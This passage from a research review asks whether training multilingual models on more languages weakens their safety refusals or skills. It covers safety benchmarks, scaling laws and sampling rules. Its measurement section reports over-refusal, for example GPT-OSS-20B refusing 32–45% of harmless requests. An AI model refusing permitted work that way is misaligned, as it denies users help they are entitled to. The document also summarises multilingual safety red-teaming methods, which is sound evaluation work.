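# Does adding more languages dilute a model's learned values and safety behaviour?

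## What would it mean for added languages to dilute a model's values?

Adding languages to a multilingual model dilutes it if the model loses ability or safety behaviour in the languages it already covers. Researchers have documented the loss of ability since 2019. Whether adding languages also weakens the conduct developers teach a model is a separate question. Conduct here means refusing a request for bomb-making instructions, answering a harmless question about fireworks, and giving the same moral judgement each time someone asks for it. A model could get worse at Finnish grammar and still refuse harmful requests as firmly as before.

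### How a model learns languages and conduct

A language model reads and writes tokens, the basic units of text that tokenization produces (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Common tokenization methods build a vocabulary by merging pieces of text that often occur together (Gurgurov, Bäumel and Anikina, 2024, *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality*). A frequent English word therefore tends to become one token, while a word from a language with little text breaks into several.

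Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following tokens in a very large body of unlabelled text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It gets nearly all of its grammar and factual knowledge from this stage. Pretraining also makes the model uneven across languages, because English, a high-resource language, has far more text available than low-resource languages such as Maltese or Odia. Alignment training comes afterwards, uses much less data, and produces most of the model's refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

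The data for this second stage is mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English. Safety research also focuses mostly on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics venues and counted 118 English-only safety papers for 2024, compared with 35 that covered another language or several languages. It also examined 24 leading models with published technical reports. Of these models, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one.

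Part of the reason is practical. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, list the obstacles: native speakers willing to write harmful prompts are slow and costly to recruit, expert testers rarely cover small languages at scale, and machine translation keeps English names and settings. A well-aligned model will also often refuse to translate a harmful prompt. To avoid these refusals, they cut the harmful words out of a prompt, translate the innocuous template that remains, and fill the gaps with words in the target language. This produced a corpus of more than a million prompts in 44 languages, so the shortage is easing.

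### Three budgets

The idea that languages compete for capacity inside a model comes from Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), who built XLM-R, a model that fills in masked words in 100 languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, they argued that each language added to a model of fixed size leaves less capacity for the rest. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved performance, especially in low-resource languages, but adding more lowered it overall. Average accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They named this the curse of multilinguality, and showed that widening the network of a 30-language model restored its performance to that of the 7-language one. XLM-R was not built to converse or refuse requests, so the finding concerns ability only. Later work has measured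 the size of the effect in newer models.

Adding languages can leave each one with less training text and fewer alignment examples, as well as a smaller share of the model's capacity. In the invented figures below, each language gets an equal share of a fixed total.

| Fixed total | 1 language | 5 languages | 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion tokens of pretraining text | 1,000 billion | 200 billion | 43 billion |
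| 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.35 billion |
| 50,000 alignment examples | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2,174 |

Adding 22 languages to a model trained on 1,000 billion tokens of English reduces the English text to 43 billion tokens only if the developer keeps the total fixed and splits it evenly. Few developers do either. The sampling rule usually gives English a larger share, and a developer with enough money can add the other languages without removing any English text.

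**Parameters per language.** This row is the least literal, because most parameters serve every language at once and no block of 0.35 billion is set aside for Korean. A model that has learned in English that Paris is the capital of France may not need to store the fact again for Korean. Crowding should be worst where languages have least in common, most obviously in vocabulary. Conneau and colleagues found that widening the network did not fully restore their 100-language model's performance. They attributed this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 tokens regardless of the number of languages.

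**Alignment examples per language.** A developer can divide a fixed set of examples among the languages or translate the whole set into each one. Dividing 50,000 examples evenly over 23 languages leaves about 2,174 in each. Translating all of them gives 1.15 million in total, and English keeps its full 50,000. Published experiments differ on this, which affects what they can show. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained one version of a model on 2,889 English examples and another on 34,668 examples, 2,889 in each of 12 languages. Because English kept its full set, their comparison can show whether the other eleven languages interfere, but not whether behaviour in English gets worse when there are fewer English examples.

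Are 2,174 examples too few? That depends on transfer, the help that training in one language gives to another. As a rough model, let each example in another language be worth a fraction *t* of an English one. The effective number of examples for English is then

2,174 + *t* × 47,826.

With no transfer (*t* = 0), the model has 2,174 examples to learn from in English. With *t* = 0.5 it effectively has about 26,000, and with *t* = 1 it effectively has all 50,000. A negative *t* would mean interference, where examples in other languages do harm. Real transfer varies from one pair of languages to the next, so no single *t* exists, but the calculation shows that dilution under this budget requires either weak transfer or a behaviour that takes a great many examples to learn.

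### Dilution and non-transfer

People who say that a model is "less safe in other languages" often mean non-transfer, the failure of a behaviour learned in some languages to appear in another, rather than dilution. Suppose a model aligned only in English answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely in English and 30% in Swahili. That gap is non-transfer, and testing one model is enough to show it. Now suppose the developer repeats the training with Swahili and 21 more languages added, and the unsafe rate falls to 5% in Swahili but rises to 8% in English. The rise in English is dilution, and showing it requires giving the same test in the same language to two models that differ only in their training languages.

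The distinction between non-transfer and dilution matters in practice because adding examples in more languages is the remedy for the first and the suspected cause of the second. A developer who sees a result of 30% in Swahili will want to add Swahili examples. The question is whether doing so would weaken the model's values or safety behaviour in English.

Krasnodębska and colleagues give a real example of the first pattern. They started from a 70-billion-parameter model in Llama, Meta's family of open models. Others had already removed its ability to refuse, and it answered 81% of harmful English requests and 73% of Slovenian ones unsafely. Preference training on English alone cut the unsafe rate to almost zero in English but left it at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages brought the Slovenian and Slovak rates down to 1.5% and 0.7%, while the English rate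 stayed at zero. This model therefore showed clear non-transfer and no dilution, subject to the earlier reservation about the size of the English set.

Most published results compare languages within a single model, so they provide evidence only about non-transfer. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 across the other five languages. These results don't show whether the English score would have been different if the model had never been trained on Hindi.

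A poor safety score in English is not enough to show dilution either. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of one set of harmful requests in English and 5.3% in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 combinations of model and sampling settings and found English the least safe language in 22 of them. Those 22 included every configuration of the Grok and DeepSeek families but only two from Claude, which suggests that the cause lies in how particular developers train their models. We can't tell whether the extra languages contributed without comparing each model to an otherwise identical one trained on fewer languages.

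Averages over languages can mislead for either purpose. Yong and colleagues reworked one set of published scores and found that Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69.3% harmless answers over ten languages but only 18.4% in Bengali. An average can also hide dilution, because it can rise when twenty new languages improve and English gets worse.

### Measuring safety in more than one language

The basic measure is the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely (papers usually call it the attack success rate). A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on this measure, so careful studies also report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Neuwinger and colleagues create matched pairs of requests by filling the same template once with a harmful item and once with a harmless one. On their tests, OpenAI's open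 model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to about 0.5% of translated requests but refused between 32% and 45% of the matching harmless ones. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Developers use both measures too. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's model, gives safety scores for nine languages and compares them with over-refusal.

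Another model usually marks the answers, and it is less accurate in some languages than in others. Government AI safety institutes from several countries compared a model's verdicts with those of human annotators in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and under 5% of English answers. Typically, the judge model passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. These errors distort a comparison between languages more than a test for dilution, because in a dilution test the same judge marks the same language twice and a steady bias largely cancels.

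A model may also answer in the wrong language. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) coined the term language confusion for replies that are wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for. Their main measure, the line-level pass rate, is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. Llama 3 70B averaged 46% over 15 languages and scored zero in Korean, because it kept answering in English. Its successor, Llama 3.1, scored 99%. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar jump for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after fine-tuning on multilingual instructions, so at least here, more languages in the training data went with better behaviour. A safety score will count an English refusal to a Korean question as a refusal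 even if the user cannot read it. *LinguaMap* (2026) accordingly scores correctness and language separately.

Garbled answers cause more trouble because a judge that checks for harmful help counts gibberish as safe, although the model has not declined anything. Gaikwad ran into this with copyright prompts. The Llama model reproduced English song lyrics on request but failed to do so in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Gaikwad dropped those prompts from the results. Vij and colleagues describe a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama that produced unrelated text about an American actress, partly in English. Their annotators added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

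The effect on the numbers can be large. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sorted GPT-4's answers to harmful prompts into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and left the irrelevant ones out when they computed the harmful rate:

harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless).

In Kamba, a language of Kenya, 35% of the answers were irrelevant, and 28% of the rest were harmful. As a share of all answers, the harmful rate is about 18%, which makes the model look a third safer because it failed to understand some prompts. A test for dilution could be misleading in the same way. If adding languages made a model less coherent in a language it already covered, its rate of unsafe answers in that language might fall, making the model look safer when it had only become less capable.

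The problem of incomprehension passing for safety seems to have shrunk a good deal for recent models in the better-covered languages. Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of Grok's apparently safe answers outside English were really incomprehension, and correcting for them moved the unsafe-answer rate by less than one percentage point. In Javanese, where Shen and colleagues had found 21% of GPT-4's answers irrelevant, the later GPT-4.1 mini had an incomprehension rate of 0.32%, though the two teams used different prompts and definitions. *Minionese* (2026) discards incoherent answers before computing any rate, and found almost none from three small models in 18 languages. However, its filter checks only for very short replies, broken characters and text in neither English nor the target language, so a fluent reply that misses the point counts as safe.

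## How much does each added language cost in ability?

In 2019, Conneau and colleagues showed that adding languages can reduce a model's ability. Researchers have since estimated how large the loss is, when it appears and how far a bigger model reduces it. Their experiments measure how well a model predicts text or performs tasks such as parsing a sentence. None tested refusal or values, so they can't show whether adding languages dilutes either.

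### A scaling law for the number of languages

The most extensive measurements come from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using web text in more than 400 languages, and tested the models in 48 of those languages. In 240 of the runs the model learned two languages. In another 120 it learned between 4 and 50, with the same amount of text in each, and these runs supply most of the evidence on crowding. To describe it, the team fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

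L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss in one language, K is the number of languages in training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in that language. The other symbols are constants estimated from the runs.

L∞ is the floor. Nobody can predict every next word, so some error would remain even for an enormous model with unlimited text.

The middle term is the error due to limited capacity. It shrinks as the model grows and rises with the number of languages at a rate set by φ, estimated at 0.11. If each language needed its own separate parameters, φ would equal α. The paper's other figures imply that α is about 0.45, so the error rises far more slowly than it would without sharing. By this law, an 8-billion-parameter model that serves 23 languages has the same capacity term as a model of about 3.7 billion parameters that serves one. Dividing the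 parameters equally would give each language only 0.35 billion.

The last term is the error due to limited text. Its exponent ψ is −0.04, and the minus sign means that languages help each other, so each one needs less text as more are added. With 23 languages and equal text in each, the term is as low as if every language had about 2.35 times as much text. On average, a token in another language therefore helps about 6% as much as a token in the language itself.

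Suppose a developer goes from 10 languages to 100 and keeps the number of tokens in each language the same. The capacity term grows by about 29% (10^0.11 ≈ 1.29), and the data term shrinks by about 9% (10^−0.04 ≈ 0.91). The net effect depends on how much each term contributes to the avoidable loss. In a small model trained on a lot of text, most of the avoidable loss comes from the capacity term, so adding languages makes the model worse. In a model with the most compute-efficient balance of size and text, the data term makes up about three-quarters of the avoidable loss, and the two changes almost cancel out.

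Keeping the tokens per language constant takes ten times as much text in total, and the data term then falls by 9%. If the developer keeps the total fixed instead, each language gets a tenth of the text it had, and the data term rises by about 28%. In a well-balanced model, nearly all the damage therefore comes from splitting a fixed amount of text. These figures for 100 languages are extrapolated, since the evenly mixed runs stopped at 50.

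The same law shows what is needed to add languages without making the model worse at any of them. Longpre and colleagues calculated this for four times as many languages, and the figures for ten times as many follow from the same exponents.

| Number of languages | Parameters | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | × 1.4 | × 0.69 | × 2.74 | × 3.8 |
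| 10 times as many | × 1.75 | × 0.53 | × 5.3 | × 9.3 |

Each language needs less text than before because it benefits from the others, but the total amount of text still has to grow. Training one model on all the languages takes almost as much computation as training four separate models on a quarter of the languages each, but the single model needs to be only 1.4 times the size of each of the four. In an ordinary model, extra parameters mean extra computation for every token. A mixture of experts largely avoids this because it uses only a few of its blocks of parameters at a time. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fits a similar law to such models.

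The law fits the runs well, with an R² of at least 0.87 (1 would be a perfect fit). Its main weakness is that it assumes equal amounts of text in each language. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, so a developer who wants equal amounts must either repeat the Swahili many times or discard nearly all the English. The law also has no term for text quality, which Foroutan and colleagues (2025) consider more important than the number of languages, according to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026).

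### Which languages help or hurt each other

An average over many languages hides large differences between pairs. To measure these, Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on one language alone and on two languages mixed half and half. They then compared how many tokens each model needed to reach the same loss in the language of interest, the target:

transfer score = (2 × tokens for the one-language model − tokens for the two-language model) ÷ tokens for the one-language model.

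Suppose one model is trained on 42 billion tokens of Spanish and another on equal parts Spanish and Portuguese. If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them Spanish, to do equally well in Spanish, the Portuguese neither helped nor hurt, and the score is zero. If it needs 63 billion tokens, the score is +0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

The team measured the transfer score directly only for pairs drawn from ten languages. They predicted the other scores in a 38-by-38 table of languages from an experiment that needed less compute. In it, they took a model already trained on about 420 languages, trained it further on just one, and measured how its loss changed in the others. The predictions agreed well with the direct measurements (R² of 0.85), but most of the table's 1,444 entries are estimates.

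Sharing a script made the most difference. Language pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. By the definition above, a model needed about 12% more text in the target language when the scripts matched and about 20% more when they didn't. Belonging to the same language family also helped, though less. Close relatives, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, showed clear gains. At the other extreme, Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language.

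The transfer score combines the benefit of extra text with the loss from sharing capacity, while the scaling law separates the two. The score can be negative even when the extra text is useful, so the interference in the average pair is consistent with the scaling law, in which languages help each other. In pairs that interfered, such as English and Chinese, the harm shrank towards zero as the models grew.

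How much one language helps another barely predicts how much the second helps the first. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Persian did not. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other language, yet it gained less from them than they gained from it. Longpre and colleagues also found that English needed the most extra compute to reach a given loss when training was multilingual rather than single-language, so if added languages dilute ability, English is a likely place for it to happen.

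Script probably matters because languages written in the same letters can share tokens in the model's vocabulary. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) tested the role of script by converting text from seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, into Latin letters and training new models on it. Both helpful and harmful influence between languages grew, but the helpful influence grew more. *AfroScope* (2026) applied the transfer score to models that identify African languages, and found that very close varieties, such as spoken Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, improved each other's accuracy but made the probabilities the models assigned less reliable. Language family alone predicted nothing in that study.

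Sharing a vocabulary between languages may also reduce ability. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) tested 24 older models on words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In both English and Spanish, multilingual models matched human judgements less closely than single-language models, even after accounting for model size. The multilingual models split more words into several tokens, and their internal representations of different words were more alike. These two differences and a measure of attention to the surrounding words accounted for the whole gap, but the analysis is correlational, so it can't establish which of them causes it.

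Knowing how much languages help each other makes loss easier to predict. Longpre and colleagues fitted another equation for uneven mixtures, which counts text in the target language in full and gives text in other languages less weight. This works like the effective number of alignment examples calculated earlier, but with a separate *t* for each of the languages that most often appeared alongside the target. On mixtures not used to fit it, the equation reached an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.61 and 0.70 for two earlier laws. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also bases its predictions on transfer between languages, and reports a close fit for models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters.

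### How much room languages need in principle

None of this shows that crowding is unavoidable. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, approached the question mathematically. A model represents a word or sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space, and the length of the list is the number of dimensions. The authors asked how many dimensions a model would need to represent many languages perfectly, and set three conditions:

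- Within each language, meanings must keep the same pattern of near and far, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in German as well as in English.
- A word must be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning.
- No two points may coincide, or even come closer than a fixed distance.

The proof builds such a space by starting with one that represents concepts well in a single language, then adding a short list of extra numbers for each language, the same for all its words. The English "dog" and the German *Hund* share the numbers for the concept and differ only in the numbers for the language. Since every German word has the same extra numbers, German meanings keep their original pattern. Translations stay close together as long as the lists for any two languages are similar enough.

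The remaining packing problem is how many of these lists can be similar without being too similar. The lists correspond to points on a sphere, and the number of points that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of extra dimensions therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can make it grow more slowly.

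By one calculation, 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly all those in the world. If 7,000 points are scattered at random under suitable constraints, the chance that at least one pair ends up too close together or too far apart is at most 82%, so some arrangement must work. Thirty is less than 1% of the 3,584 dimensions that the 8-billion-parameter model in the scaling experiments uses.

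The result rules out one explanation of the curse, that a model has no room to keep the meanings of many languages apart, but it doesn't explain why real models get worse. Training may never find the ideal arrangement. The proof also assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and the authors acknowledge that concepts peculiar to one language would need more room. Finally, the proof is about dimensions and doesn't include the parameters a model needs to learn which Finnish words go with which concepts and how Finnish grammar works.

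Bafna and colleagues tested for the curse of multilinguality by training small four-layer models on up to 100 languages. Their eight set-ups varied whether the total amount of text was fixed, whether languages got equal shares, and whether all the languages were tested or only the ten with the most text. In four set-ups, every measure of the embeddings worsened as languages were added. In most of the other four, the tested languages kept plenty of text. For instance, when the ten largest languages kept all their text, their results stayed roughly stable no matter how many others were added. This agrees with the scaling law, in which most of the loss in a well-balanced model comes from splitting the text.

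### Where small models run out of capacity

Adding languages can dilute a small model's skill even when each language keeps its full amount of text. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, studied models that read text as images and so have no vocabulary to divide among languages. They trained an 86-million-parameter model on English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian, then trained others of the same size on 8 and 16 languages. Each language always had the same amount of text, and the models went over it the same number of times. From 4 to 16 languages, results in the original four fell on all five benchmarks.

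The scores on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, show the size of the effect and what extra capacity did.

| Parameters | Languages | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 4 | 76.2 |
| 86 million | 8 | 75.3 and 75.6 |
| 86 million | 16 | 73.3 |
| 307 million | 16 | 79.6 |

An English-only model scored 78.7, but it had four times as much English text as the others. The larger 16-language model did better than the smaller models on every benchmark, so the extra capacity more than made up for the loss. It may not have removed the curse, though, because Kesen and colleagues trained no 307-million-parameter model on only four languages, and such a model might have scored higher still. They also trained each version only once, so the small differences may be chance.

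Of the two eight-language models, one gained four languages in the Latin alphabet and scored 75.3 in English, while the other gained four in new scripts and scored 75.6. English therefore did no better when the added languages shared its alphabet. This fits the idea that a shared script helps mainly through shared tokens, which these models don't have, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

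The decline was steeper in a much smaller model. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a 1.49-million-parameter model to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones, using 1 to 12 languages across 390 runs. The model was scored on the share of necessary corrections it made, after subtracting the errors it introduced. The average score for ten of the languages was 0.312 when the model learned one language alone, peaked at 0.316 with two, and fell to 0.191 with all twelve. The largest drops were in Dutch, from 0.464 alone to 0.164, and in English, from 0.384 to 0.088.

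In those runs, the total amount of data grew as languages were added. When Rahbar held it fixed, the fall from the peak was 52% instead of 40%, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Limited capacity is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Some of the decline may also come from fewer passes over the data, because training stopped after at most 8,000 steps, which allows about 58 passes over the English data alone but only about 7 over the data for all twelve languages. Testing a larger model would have helped to identify the cause, but Rahbar tested only one size.

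Spanish and Italian, by contrast, improved when the model had learned other languages too, though it still introduced more errors than it corrected in both. The Spanish score rose from −0.847 when the model learned Spanish alone to −0.451 when it learned all twelve languages. Spanish and Italian had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, about 550 and 920 respectively, which is probably why they had more to gain from the other languages.

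All of these models learned their languages from scratch, whereas alignment training adjusts a model that already knows them. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) tested something closer to alignment training. It trained existing Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models further on mathematics and API calling (issuing correct commands to other software) in a growing number of languages. Accuracy generally rose or held steady as languages were added, and low-resource languages gained most. The only clear decline was in API calling by the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which improved up to four or five languages and then slipped slightly. Qwen-3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains in API calling.

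## How does the sampling rule decide which languages lose?

In a well-balanced model, most of the damage from adding languages comes from dividing a fixed amount of text among more of them. Developers rarely divide it equally. They choose a sampling rule, which sets how often training draws on each language and therefore whether the damage falls on English, on other languages with a lot of text, such as German and Japanese, or on those with little.

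### Sampling temperature

The simplest rule is to sample from the natural distribution, so a language with 90% of the available text gets 90% of the training, and languages with little text get almost nothing. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) puts the English share under this rule at 94.3% for a model covering English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia.

Many multilingual models therefore use a sampling temperature, written τ (tau), to even out the shares:

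share of a language = (its text size)^(1/τ) ÷ the sum of (text size)^(1/τ) over all languages.

At τ = 1, each language is sampled in proportion to its amount of text. As τ rises, the shares approach equality. Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens of text. At τ = 3.3, raising each size to the power 1/3.3 gives 7.86, 3.91 and 2.01. Dividing each by their sum gives sampling shares of about 57%, 28% and 15%, compared with 90%, 9% and 1% at τ = 1.

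The smallest language can reach 15% only by repeating its text. The table shows how many tokens training draws from each language in a run of 1,000 billion tokens, with the number of passes over that language's text in brackets.

| Rule | 900 billion available | 90 billion available | 10 billion available |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 900 (1 pass) | 90 (1 pass) | 10 (1 pass) |
| τ = 3.3 | 570 (0.6) | 284 (3.2) | 146 (14.6) |
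| Equal shares | 333 (0.4) | 333 (3.7) | 333 (33) |

At τ = 3.3, the largest language loses more than a third of its text, and much of the replacement text is the same 10 billion tokens repeated.

Real collections are far more lopsided. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) used mC4, a web collection with over 92,000 times as much English text as Yoruba. Sampling at a temperature of 3.33, the value used for XLM-R and Google's mT5, cuts that ratio to about 31 to 1. A training run of a trillion tokens then repeats the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times.

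So much repetition leads to overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text in the same language. Chung and colleagues looked for it in Yoruba at three model sizes. At τ = 3.33, the smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one a little, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, a lot. When training ran longer, the smallest overfitted too. So crowding harms a bigger model less, but repetition harms it more. The harm may also spread beyond Yoruba. The team cites an earlier finding that repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times can hurt a model as much as halving its size.

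Even without severe overfitting, a higher temperature makes a model worse at large languages and better at small ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares τ = 1.43 with τ = 3.33 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reports perplexity, a measure computed from loss (lower is better). The higher temperature raised perplexity in all four high-resource languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. It lowered perplexity in both medium-resource languages and in the one low-resource language, where it fell from 3.55 to 3.22. The model's developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they decided not to over-sample the small ones.

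### From 25 languages to 400

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of how the sampling rule affects dilution. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. English always made up 40% of the text, and the other 60% came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 other languages with the most text. They ran the series twice, once with the natural distribution for those other languages and once with τ = 3.3.

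| Languages besides English | English loss, natural | English loss, τ = 3.3 | Tokens for the 25 largest, natural | Tokens for the 25 largest, τ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 56 billion | 40 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55 billion | 31 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55 billion | 25 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55 billion | 22 billion |

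Under the natural distribution, English loss ended exactly where it started. At τ = 3.3 it rose by 0.032, which makes perplexity about 3% worse, even though the model saw as much English as before. Loss in the other languages stayed stable under the natural distribution and rose by up to about 0.1 at τ = 3.3.

The right-hand columns explain most of this. At τ = 3.3, the 25 largest languages besides English lose nearly two-thirds of their text to the added languages. Under the natural distribution they lose about 8%, because the 375 added languages get only 5 billion tokens between them. The last 200 share about 10 million, or 50,000 tokens each, which is less than one novel. No model can learn much of a language from that. The natural distribution protects the large languages partly by giving the model very little text in the small ones. The stable losses in this series therefore show that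 including a language in the training data can have little effect on the others, but they don't show that the model serves that language's speakers well.

Foroutan and colleagues repeated the comparison to separate the effect of more languages from the effect of less text. Each time they added languages, they increased the total amount of text so that the existing languages kept as much as they had in the previous run. Adding languages under the natural distribution again caused no harm. At τ = 3.3 the existing languages still got worse, though by less than before. This remaining decline is dilution in the strict sense, since these languages had lost no text. The team attributes it to the quality of the added text, because web text in very small languages is often noisy and a high temperature gives it a large share of the training data.

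Their benchmark scores for English are harder to interpret. With the natural distribution, the average fell from 50.1% with 25 languages to 49.6% with 400, and at τ = 3.3 it fell from 43.2% to 42.1%. Both changes are within the margin of error of about 1.9 points. The gap between the two rules is much larger, at about seven points, and it already existed with 25 languages, when English had the same amount of text and almost the same loss under both rules. The paper's explanation is that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more text under the natural distribution. But that benefit should also lower the loss.

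In a further experiment meant to support the explanation, the team left English out of training and changed the balance between large and small languages. English loss fell as the large languages got more text. But it tracked the amount of Slavic text at least as closely as the amount of Germanic text, so the result may reflect how much good text those languages have rather than how closely they are related to English.

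### Does English crowd out the rest?

In the same paper, Foroutan and colleagues also test the reverse worry, that a large amount of English harms the other languages. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the English share under two budgets.

With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, adding English meant removing text in other languages. Loss in those languages held roughly steady until English reached about 40% of the total, and got worse from 50% upwards. When the other languages instead kept a fixed 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, up to a total of 225 billion, English could make up 60% of the training text without harming them. The pattern was the same at both model sizes, which suggests that a language does worse when there is too little training text in it, and that its percentage of the mixture matters much less.

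The team also tried Russian in place of English as the dominant language, in a mixture of Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic. English and Russian helped the smaller languages about equally when the dominant language made up no more than 50% of the mixture. Above 60%, when the smaller languages had little text left, Russian helped slightly more. Using English and Russian together worked best.

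If languages interfere with one another, introducing them in stages might seem to help, because the model could master some before it meets the rest. Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules:

- all languages from the start;
- English alone for the first quarter of training, then everything;
- English alone for a quarter, then English with Arabic, Chinese and Russian for a quarter, then everything;
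- those four languages for the first quarter, then everything.

The non-English languages reached nearly the same final loss under every schedule. English reached a lower loss when it came first, but only because those schedules contained more English text in total. Each time new languages were added, loss in the earlier ones jumped and then recovered. The recovery depended on keeping the earlier languages in the mixture.

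### Why this seems to contradict the scaling law

Longpre and colleagues found that loss grows steadily with the number of languages, while Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse of multilinguality at their scale. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two teams set up their experiments.

One difference between the two studies is the sampling rule. Longpre and colleagues gave every language in a mixture the same share. If Foroutan and colleagues had done that with 400 languages, the 25 largest would have fallen from a combined 60 billion tokens to less than 4 billion. They kept 22 billion at τ = 3.3 and 55 billion under the natural distribution. Adding a language therefore takes far more data from the existing ones under Longpre and colleagues' rule than under either of Foroutan and colleagues' rules.

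The studies also start from different baselines. The scaling-law study compared each multilingual model with one trained on a single language. In the test with up to 400 languages, the model with the fewest already had 26, counting English, so the test can't show any cost of adding the first 25. The scaling law's exponent for capacity implies that the error due to limited capacity grows by about 43% between 1 language and 26, and by another 35% between 26 and 401. Nearly half of the total increase would therefore come before the test's starting point. Consistent with this, the Gamayun developers found that the same amount of English text produced a worse model in multilingual training than in training on English alone.

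The two studies hardly conflict on English, which kept its 40 billion tokens throughout. For a language that keeps its text as the number of languages grows from 26 to 401, the law predicts that the capacity term rises by about 35% and the data term falls by about 10%. In a well-balanced model these changes nearly cancel, leaving a net rise of about 1%. This estimate is an extrapolation far beyond the law's data, but it agrees with the flat English losses under the natural distribution.

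The sampling rule and the baseline don't explain the small decline at τ = 3.3 among languages that kept all their text. Poor text in the added languages could cause it, and so could limited capacity. The scaling law doesn't account for text quality, and Foroutan and colleagues didn't vary it separately, so neither study separates the two possible causes.

### Capping repetition

A single temperature sets both the balance among large languages and the amount of repetition in small ones, so a developer can't adjust one without changing the other. Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to control the two separately. The developer fixes the total training budget and the maximum number of passes over any language's text. UniMax then goes through the languages from smallest to largest and allots each an equal share of the remaining budget. If a language would need too many passes to fill its share,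 it gets only the maximum number, and the unused budget is shared among the languages that follow.

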